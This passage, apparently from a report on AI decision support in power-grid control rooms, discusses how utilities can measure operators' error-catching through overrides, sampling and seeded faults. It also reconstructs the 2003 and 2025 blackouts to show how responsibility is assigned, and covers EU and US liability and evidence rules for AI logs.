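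In another scenario, the participant found a solution in study mode that cleared every violation, but skipped a switching step when applying it, confident that the step was unnecessary. The simulator then showed equipment outside its limits again, so the participant's reason for skipping the step, if stated, would have been sincere but wrong.

### Hiding the advice, and asking experts

A utility can also run the AI silently, storing its recommendations without showing them to operators, and count how often the operators' decisions differ from them. This shows what operators would do without the tool, but not how they respond to its advice, and someone still has to judge which was right in each disagreement. The method also assumes that operators will keep the same skills and habits once they have the tool.

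For day-ahead advice, the utility can instead ask operators to record their own plan before they see the recommendation. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a drone security experiment that logged operators' decisions before and after they used the AI interface. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains two measures that such records make possible. Relative AI-reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when the person was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

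Cases in which the person's plan already matched the advice count towards neither measure, because agreement in those cases doesn't show reliance. Ordinary acceptance logs can't distinguish these cases. Asking people for their plan before showing them the advice would identify them, but would take too long when a line is already overloaded.

Expert review can cover cases that a simulator can't, such as a choice that depended on a crew's location. The experts should see the record without the operator's decision or the outcome, so that hindsight doesn't affect their judgement. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) offers some support for expert review. When experts assessed a machine-learning model trained on data from the eastern U.S. grid, their confidence scores predicted model behaviour that the model's own scores alone could not.

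When errors are rare, the experts who review recommendations must be very accurate. If they wrongly mark 5% of the 950 correct recommendations as errors, they add about 48 false errors to the 50 real ones. Having two experts judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce this problem. Some cases should stay "undecided", and the utility should report how many.

### Why accepted recommendations need review too

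Every error that an operator failed to catch is among the accepted recommendations, which utilities will want to review after the overrides, since an override marks a disagreement. A reviewer who read only B's 100 overrides would find five errors and miss the other 45.

A reviewer can fill this gap by checking a random sample of accepted recommendations. In a sample of 300 of the 900 that B accepted, about 15 would be wrong, which suggests 45 in all. Adding the five errors that B caught gives an estimated 50 errors and an error-catch rate of 10%. For A, the sample would contain only about three errors, so the estimate would be much less certain.

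If the sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on *p*, the true share of errors among accepted recommendations. The chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* is 0.99%, close to 3 ÷ 300. The utility could then be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%, but up to nine of the 900 could still be wrong.

The rule requires a random sample of independent cases and reviewers who recognise every error. Three hundred recommendations from one stormy afternoon, all based on the same faulty sensor, are closer to one case than to 300. If reviewers miss a quarter of the errors, the limit rises to about 1.3%. A utility can sample urgent recommendations more heavily, as long as it calculates the results for each group separately before combining them.

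*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping and asking people for their reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree. Control room software could prompt operators for a reason after one in twenty acceptances, chosen at random, because asking every time would burden them.

In the hospital studies of drug alerts, reviewers judged most of the overrides they checked appropriate. But because they reviewed only overrides, their findings don't show how many good or bad alerts doctors followed, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of bad alerts doctors caught.

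A more basic problem with the comparison to control rooms is that drug alerts and grid recommendations can arrive at different points in a decision. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a treatment, so overriding it is the easy way to carry on. A grid recommendation may arrive before the operator has a plan, which makes accepting it the easy choice. Doctors' habit of clicking through alerts is therefore poor evidence that operators will resist advice, and operators may well tend to accept it. Reviewers can also check a patient's chart weeks later, whereas the state of a grid changes within minutes.

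### Experiments with wrong advice

In experiments, researchers can avoid the missing-outcome problem because they decide in advance which advice is wrong. Much of this work concerns automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it in aviation and monitoring tasks. People act on a system's wrong advice, or they overlook problems that the system fails to flag. Override logs can't show the second form, because there is no recommendation to override.

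The same report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. For a control room, this implies that changing a recommended 80 MW to 50 MW should take no more clicks than accepting the recommendation.

Expertise doesn't prevent over-reliance on AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested pilots and found strong over-reliance when the AI only gave recommendations. With recommendations, the pilots thought beyond the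 system's limits significantly less than with the baseline version, and they were no faster than with a design that supported their thinking throughout the flight.

Other results are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the U.S. Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work that matched their jobs, and studies that found bias under similar conditions found much less of it. This suggests that figures from online workers overstate the risk for grid operators, although the results for radiologists and pilots show that expertise doesn't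 eliminate it.

Evidence on how pressure affects oversight is mixed. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people who were short of time relied on automation more in some experiments and less in others. A utility therefore can't assume that its operators catch errors at the same rate in a storm as on a quiet day.

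Studies of plant and grid operators are scarce and do not settle the main question. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, through three emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided the participants into four groups of 23 and added support from one group to the next, starting with filtered alarms, then on-screen procedures and finally AI advice. Comparing the last two groups can therefore isolate the effect of the AI, but the experiment tested how support helped people handle faults, not whether they could reject deliberately wrong advice.

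In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested TenneT's GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators averaged 90% on 11 tasks, and none failed a task outright. But the researchers didn't include situations in which the AI offered a poor solution, so the study shows that operators can use the tool but not how often they would catch its errors.

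### Testing operators with known errors

A utility can measure the error-catch rate directly by placing wrong recommendations in simulator training, since putting them on a live control-room screen would be dangerous. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls these seeded faults and suggests tracking how many of them reviewers catch over time.

AI tools in laboratory studies often make errors at a far higher rate than tools in actual use. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested medical decisions with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, which balanced having enough errors to study against keeping participants' trust. Six errors would appear in about 24 cases at that rate, compared with about 120 at the example tool's 5% error rate, and operators may become less watchful during the longer gaps between errors. Results from a training exercise with many errors could therefore overestimate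 the share of errors the same operators would catch at work.

Small tests are also imprecise. An operator who catches 10 of 20 seeded faults has a measured rate of 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. Results for a whole shift team would be more useful than a ranking of individuals.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such tests with checklists. An auditor can easily confirm that a stop button exists or that staff have received training, but neither shows that staff detect errors. The AI Act leaves room for the checklist approach. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and someone can be aware of a bias and still show it.

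Empirical tests cost more, need specialists and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using them where a checklist gives no clear answer. Shared test scenarios could lower the cost. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the AI4REALNET project has defined 12 scenarios and 62 indicators for AI in critical networks, with software that simulates cyberattacks and failures.

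### Response times as a warning sign

A very fast acceptance suggests the operator didn't examine the advice. The 14:02 display contained 18 words, which take four or five seconds to read. An operator who accepted it after two seconds can't have read it all, although one who had been watching line 12 might have needed only the "80 MW" figure.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for a decision, and monitoring how many decisions are waiting. If a competent operator needs 40 seconds to check a recommendation but a new one arrives every 15 seconds, the operator cannot review each one carefully.

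A long response time proves less, because the operator may have spent the time on the phone. Records of what the operator checked are more useful. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a congestion tool whose users can ask for an explanation or try another action in power-flow software. A log of those steps would show whether an operator had tested an alternative before accepting the tool's recommendation. Amazu and colleagues extracted similar signs from simulator logs, including reaction time and the number of procedures and plant displays opened. Some of their metrics helped predict whether people would respond correctly to an alarm. They also note that real plants log manual interventions but rarely analyse them.

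Even visible checking may be ineffective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. An operator could likewise open three screens without checking the faulty sensor.

### Detecting when the tool gets worse

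A change in the override rate can be an early sign of drift, a decline in a model's accuracy as conditions move away from its training data. If operators normally override 10% of 200 recommendations a month, the number of overrides should usually fall between 12 and 28, so a month with 35 deserves investigation. If every shift starts rejecting advice about the same substation, the network there may have changed. If only one operator's rate rises, the cause is more likely to be that person's workload, training or experience with the tool.

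Trust can also change the override rate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that users' trust correlated positively with accepting wrong advice (0.50 to 0.78) and negatively with rejecting right advice (−0.74 to −0.90). One memorable failure could therefore lower trust and cause a month of needless overrides after the supplier has fixed the fault.

A steady override rate is weak evidence that a tool is still accurate. If the tool's error rate triples from 5% to 15% and both operators keep their earlier error-catch and false-override rates, A's override rate rises from 10% to about 17%, which would trigger a review. B's stays at 10%, because B rejects right and wrong advice equally often. Override records reveal drift only if operators can recognise errors, so the utility also needs to sample accepted advice and compare the tool's forecasts with measurements.

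### Retraining on overrides

Overrides can serve as training data, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues include learning from operators' actions in their framework for AI in critical infrastructure. The danger is in treating every override as proof that the advice was wrong and every acceptance as proof that it was right. For B's 1,000 decisions, this would mislabel 95 right recommendations as wrong and 45 of the 50 wrong ones as right, and the new model would learn from those labels.

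A model trained on correct overrides can still learn the wrong rule. If the training data omit the planned switching that justified the 50 MW decision, the model may learn to recommend 50 MW whenever line 12 reaches 104% of its limit, even on days when no switching will follow. Giving the tool the confirmed switching schedule is the better correction.

Retraining on operators' choices also makes the tool agree with them more often. The override rate then falls, even if the model has only copied their habits, and the utility loses disagreements that might have exposed a shared mistake. It is safer to use overrides to select cases for review, train only on those where experts or simulations have established the right decision, and test the new model on separate cases, including some where operators accepted the tool's advice.

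### What happens when the rate becomes a target

If managers require operators to accept 95% of recommendations, an operator can accept a recommended 80 MW and then raise the generator's output by 30 MW with a separate command, which improves the acceptance rate but makes the record less accurate. If managers require operators to override at least 5%, an operator can change 80 MW to 78 MW on quiet afternoons. Response-time targets can have a similar effect, because an operator can wait 30 seconds without thinking about the advice and then click.

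The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because of what could happen to them if its recommendation later proves right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accordingly recommends that staff working under throughput targets face no career penalty for overriding. Using the logs in disciplinary cases raises the same concern.

A utility can still set targets for its own conduct, such as reviewing 300 random acceptances a year or testing every shift team on seeded faults. If those reviews suggest that operators catch errors no better than B does, the utility can apply the EDPS's rule that an organisation should treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. For the 14:02 tool, this would mean adding independent limits and alarms that work even when the operator accepts bad advice.

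## Reconstructing an incident and assigning responsibility

After a blackout, investigators have to explain a few individual decisions using records that several companies kept for other purposes. The official inquiries into the 2003 blackout in North America and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal show how hard this can be. Neither inquiry presented its blackout as an AI failure, but an investigation of AI advice could face the same missing logs, mismatched clocks and reluctant companies.

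### North America, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit Ontario and eight U.S. states, an area with about 50 million people. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed shortly after 14:14. Operators stopped receiving alarms, and the alarm log stopped too. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the computers weren't working properly.

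Investigators had to fill the gap from other records. The rest of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. One neighbour, AEP, called at 14:32 about a line that had tripped (disconnected automatically) and reconnected, which FirstEnergy's log had not recorded. The computers automatically paged IT staff when the main server failed at 14:41 and when its backup failed at 14:54. The IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but they didn't check with the operators. The operators first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42. Without evidence of those pages, an investigator might have blamed the whole delay on inattentive operators.

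One entry in an operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14. The Task Force couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later, because the log didn't store the time of typing. If the operator wrote it at 14:14, someone in the control room knew about the failure and apparently told nobody. If the operator added it later, it shows only that the operator worked out when the last alarm had arrived.

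The records also let investigators test what people told them. FirstEnergy said it discovered the loss of its first major line while looking into a call at 15:36. The Task Force found no evidence in the control room's logs or call transcripts that the company knew of the loss until after the blackout.

The order of events was also hard to establish because more than 800 events occurred, most of them within about six minutes, and many of the clocks that timed them were not synchronised. Robertson and Boston report that clocks in different control areas differed by several minutes and that the reconstruction took three months. The Task Force recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronised recorders at every type of facility whose data an investigation might need. It also wanted utilities to retain data from automation systems for a minimum period.

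### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up an expert panel to investigate, as EU law requires. ENTSO-E's slides from the panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), don't list AI among the causes. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected, which pushed the voltage up further. Operators also had to switch shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

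The panel had a legal mandate to collect data, but much of what it needed belonged to Spanish distribution companies and generators, which were reluctant to share it and cited confidentiality. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E asked Spain's energy minister for help in *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025). It promised to keep the data confidential and use it only for the investigation.

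Lusa's *Portugal* (2025), a news agency report, describes about 150 formal requests over five months. The panel could not reconstruct the incident accurately until August. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), the problem was mainly in Spain, since the grid operators in Portugal and France delivered their data on time.

According to the final report on the blackout in Spain and Portugal, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026), the investigating panel couldn't identify why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings to provide. For some small units, such as household solar panels, no data had ever existed. More than twenty years after the 2003 blackout, the panel also had trouble ordering events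 that happened close together, because some of the data wasn't synchronised accurately enough.

The cause of an event can remain unknown even when its time is recorded precisely. Modern Power Systems describes two disconnections near Badajoz, at 12:33:16.460 and 12:33:16.820. The panel could not explain either one in its first report.

The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), submitted its own report in June 2025, using its "black box" and the data others had supplied by then. It stated that its planning had assumed generators would meet their obligations. An AI supplier could likewise use its own logs to publish the first detailed account of a failure, months before an independent inquiry had the utility's records. A contract that gives investigators prompt access to both sets of logs would reduce the supplier's advantage.

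### The line trips at 14:09

Suppose that, in another version of the 14:02 case, line 12 trips at 14:09 and part of a city loses power. The recommendation record and the operator's response are the same as before, up to the reason code at 14:03:31. If the records are complete and accurate, they establish the following:

- **Sequence.** The advice appeared at 14:02:09, the operator sent the 50 MW command at 14:03:26, and the line tripped more than five minutes later. Clock errors of a second or so can't change that order.
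- **Versions.** The tool was running program 3.2 with configuration 57, which set the 95% target.
- **Display.** The main screen recommended 80 MW, and the operator opened the alternatives, including the 50 MW option, before deciding.
- **Decision.** The operator at dispatch desk 2 chose 50 MW and gave planned work as the reason.

The trail can't establish whether the full cut would have prevented the trip. That depends on why the line tripped, and most of the evidence for this is outside the control room. Suppose the flow jumped to 416 MW at 13:59 and the line's overload protection disconnects it after ten minutes above 400 MW. Investigators might then find any of these causes:

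| Cause of the trip | Flow after a 50 MW cut | Estimated flow after an 80 MW cut | Would 80 MW have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut lowered the flow by less than the tool predicted, 0.30 MW per MW instead of 0.45 | 401 MW | 392 MW | Probably |
| Someone had wrongly set the protection to 390 MW | 393.5 MW | 380 MW | Probably, but the setting was the fault |
| The line sagged into a tree | 393.5 MW | 380 MW | Uncertain |
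| A crane touched the line | 393.5 MW | 380 MW | No |

Electrical heating in a line is roughly proportional to the square of the flow, so in the tree case the larger cut would have reduced it by about 7% (1 − (380 ÷ 393.5)²). The line would have cooled slightly and hung a little higher, but no control-room system records the small distance that determines whether it would have cleared the tree.

Trees caused the first major line failures in 2003. Three lines tripped while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so they were not overloaded. Investigators used measurements from the protection equipment to locate where one line had touched a tree, then found burn marks nearly 36 feet up a felled tree. A tree-trimming crew saw another contact. A reviewer of the 14:09 trip who looked only at the AI records could spend weeks investigating the missing 30 MW without learning whether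 a tree caused the trip.

The trail also can't establish whether the operator understood the advice. They may not have noticed that the forecast range for the 50 MW cut extended above the line's limit, or known what that meant. Investigators would have to ask the operator, preferably soon and before showing them the log, because seeing it could influence their memory. In 2003, interviews with control-room staff began five days after the blackout.

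### Causal, professional and legal responsibility

A person or company is causally responsible if something they did or failed to do contributed to the outcome. Professional responsibility depends on whether they did the job as well as a competent person would have with the same information. Legal responsibility depends on whether a law or contract imposes a consequence, such as compensation or a fine.

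FirstEnergy's failure to cut trees contributed directly to the 2003 blackout, even though an expert study for the Task Force found that the company's tree-trimming was within common industry practice. The study also found that the practice itself needed significant improvement. NERC had no tree-trimming standard at the time, and the Task Force recommended making compliance with reliability rules mandatory.

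The 2025 panel addressed only causes and, according to its slides, left liability to the authorities in each country. This separation can make people more willing to talk to investigators, but anyone seeking compensation needs another process.

For the 14:09 trip, suppose investigators find the first cause in the table, a smaller effect on the line than the tool predicted. The utility had given the supplier an outdated network model, and the tool used it to predict 393.5 MW for the 50 MW cut. Responsibility might then divide as follows:

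| Party | Causal | Professional | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The tool displayed a wrong forecast | Did it compare forecasts with measured flows and report errors? | Contract with the utility; possibly product liability to injured people |
| Utility | It supplied the outdated network model | Did it have a sound process for updating the model? | Reliability rules and negligence claims, usually including claims about its employees' conduct |
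| Supervisor | None, unless they ordered the smaller cut or ignored a request for help | Did they staff the desk properly and respond to problems? | Usually through the utility |
| Operator | They chose 50 MW, and 80 MW would probably have kept the line in service | Was the choice reasonable, given the forecast and the planned switching? | Usually through the utility, except in serious cases such as gross negligence or a crime |

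The operator's override contributed to the trip, but the operator had relied on the tool's own forecast and on a crew's confirmation that switching would soon relieve the line. On those facts, most of the professional criticism belongs with whoever should have checked the model. If the operator had invented the call with the crew, the causes of the trip would be the same, but the professional judgement of the operator would be very different.

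### Elish's moral crumple zone

The operator could still get most of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people may wrongly assign responsibility for an automated system's failure to someone who had limited control over it. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, summarises her argument as saying that the human version protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

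Elish's cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A control panel light appeared to show that a relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and reduced its emergency cooling. Anyone who knew about the cooling decision but not the light would probably judge the operators too harshly.

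Elish analyses a few prominent accidents and their media coverage, so her work shows that misplaced blame happens but not how often. An official inquiry may also be fairer than the press.

An override log containing only the 80 MW recommendation, the 50 MW command and the trip would make the problem worse, because the operator would appear to have ignored good advice. The fuller trail also includes the 393.5 MW forecast, which leads investigators to the network model. If they read it, the fuller trail protects the operator against an unfair conclusion.

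Even the fuller trail, which links the 50 MW decision to a personal account, identifies the engineer who set the 95% target only as "configuration 57" and omits the manager who postponed updating the network model. The utility can correct this by recording who approved each configuration and model, linking those approvals to the recommendations they affected, and attaching any fault notices the supplier had sent. It should also record the number of unanswered alarms at the operator's desk, because this shows how much attention the operator could give to line 12.

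### Evidence under the EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. Injured people can claim against a manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

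Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain harms, including death, injury and damage to property they don't use exclusively for work. Someone whose home ventilator stopped when line 12 tripped might have a claim. The directive wouldn't cover the utility's ruined transformer or a factory's lost production.

AI records become important because the claimant rarely has any. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within necessary and proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. A court must presume a defect in several situations, including these:

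- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

The directive's preamble applies the second presumption to products that lack the logging function required by EU or national law. A supplier that omitted Article 12 logging from a high-risk tool could therefore face a presumption that the tool was defective, but only once the AI Act's logging duty applies.

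When a case is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link, even after disclosure, the court also presumes it if the claimant shows that it is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions with evidence, which gives suppliers a good reason to keep their logs. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A supplier that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum might have no evidence to disclose or to defend itself with.

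In the 14:09 case, a claimant could argue that the wrong 393.5 MW forecast made the tool defective. The supplier would blame the utility's network model. If the court found the tool defective, the operator's choice of 50 MW would not reduce what the supplier owed the injured person, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's conduct. The supplier could then try to recover part of the money from the utility under national law.

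The disclosure rule applies only to the parties in the case. A claimant who sued only the supplier would have to use national procedural rules to obtain logs held by the utility. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### How American regulators and courts obtain records

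In the United States, FERC can subpoena witnesses and records under the Federal Power Act. NERC and its regional bodies can demand data when they check compliance, and state commissions have their own powers over the utilities they regulate. The 2003 blackout investigation relied on two 1974 federal laws that allowed the Department of Energy to copy records and question people. In Canada, the Task Force had no power to compel evidence and depended on voluntary disclosure.

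In federal civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from anyone outside the case, such as an AI supplier. A utility must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. After a large blackout, that could be the same day. The utility then has to suspend automatic deletion of these records, including the AI tool's logs.

The penalty for lost records depends partly on intent. If a utility fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records and can't replace them, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to the utility only if the utility meant to deprive the other side of them. The EU directive's presumption for failing to disclose evidence doesn't require such intent.

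*Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981) suggests how a court might treat ignored advice. During the 1977 New York blackout, a dispatcher at the state's power pool repeatedly urged Consolidated Edison's system operator to disconnect some customers to save the rest of the network, but the operator delayed. New York's highest court upheld a jury's finding that the company had been grossly negligent. A lawyer could use a rejected AI recommendation in much the same way, and to respond, the utility would need the operator's reason for rejecting it.

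### The case against logging everything

Operators have good reasons to worry about these logs. A manager could take the same records used to explain one trip and compare every operator's response times, overrides and stated reasons over several years. This concern applies mainly to response records. A recommendation record contains little about the operator, so privacy is a weak reason not to keep it.

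Logging can also encourage defensive acceptance, in which operators follow advice they doubt because doing so is easier to defend. Suppose one choice, accepting or overriding, will cause a failure and the other won't, and operators expect three times as much blame for a failed override as for a failed acceptance. For an operator who is 70% sure the advice is wrong, overriding has an expected blame of 0.9 (0.3 × 3) and accepting has an expected blame of 0.7 (0.7 × 1). An operator who wants to minimise blame would therefore accept advice that is probably wrong, and override it only when more than 75% sure that it is wrong.

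Some evidence suggests that people judge decisions to accept or reject AI advice unevenly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 U.S. adults to act as jurors in hypothetical medical cases. Doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care reduced their risk of liability, but those who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. The study concerned medicine, but a grid operator would have a similar incentive.

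Self-incrimination is a narrower problem. The U.S. Fifth Amendment protects individuals from having to give evidence against themselves, but not companies, and response records belong to the utility. A prosecutor could obtain the operator's 14:03:31 reason code even if the operator refused to testify. An explanation written after the trip is more sensitive because the operator writes it knowing an investigation may follow. After a serious incident, the utility could suspend the usual end-of-shift note and let the operator give an account to investigators instead, with a representative present.

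Aviation deals with similar worries by restricting how authorities use recordings. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use airlines' cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. In the EU, voice recordings can be used only for safety investigations, unless the competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future investigations.

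Non-punitive reporting encourages people to describe mistakes that recorded data alone would not explain. Since the 1970s, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days and meets certain other conditions, the FAA doesn't impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A utility could adopt a similar rule for overrides and discipline operators only for gross negligence, deliberate harm or false entries. The rule should also cover operators who accept bad recommendations, or it would shift the unequal blame from operators who override the AI to those who follow it.

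Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. For control-room tools, this duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties. It doesn't require the workers' consent or expressly require the utility to explain who will read their override history. Data protection law covers part of that gap by requiring utilities to tell staff why they collect personal data and allowing operators to request copies of their own. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, also has a say in introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

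If a utility used AI to rate its operators from their override records, the rating system could be high-risk, since Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. The utility would be safer analysing overrides by shift team, letting managers see an individual's records only for a named incident, and logging each request. These limits couldn't stop a court or regulator from ordering disclosure, so operators would need legislation like that in aviation for stronger protection.
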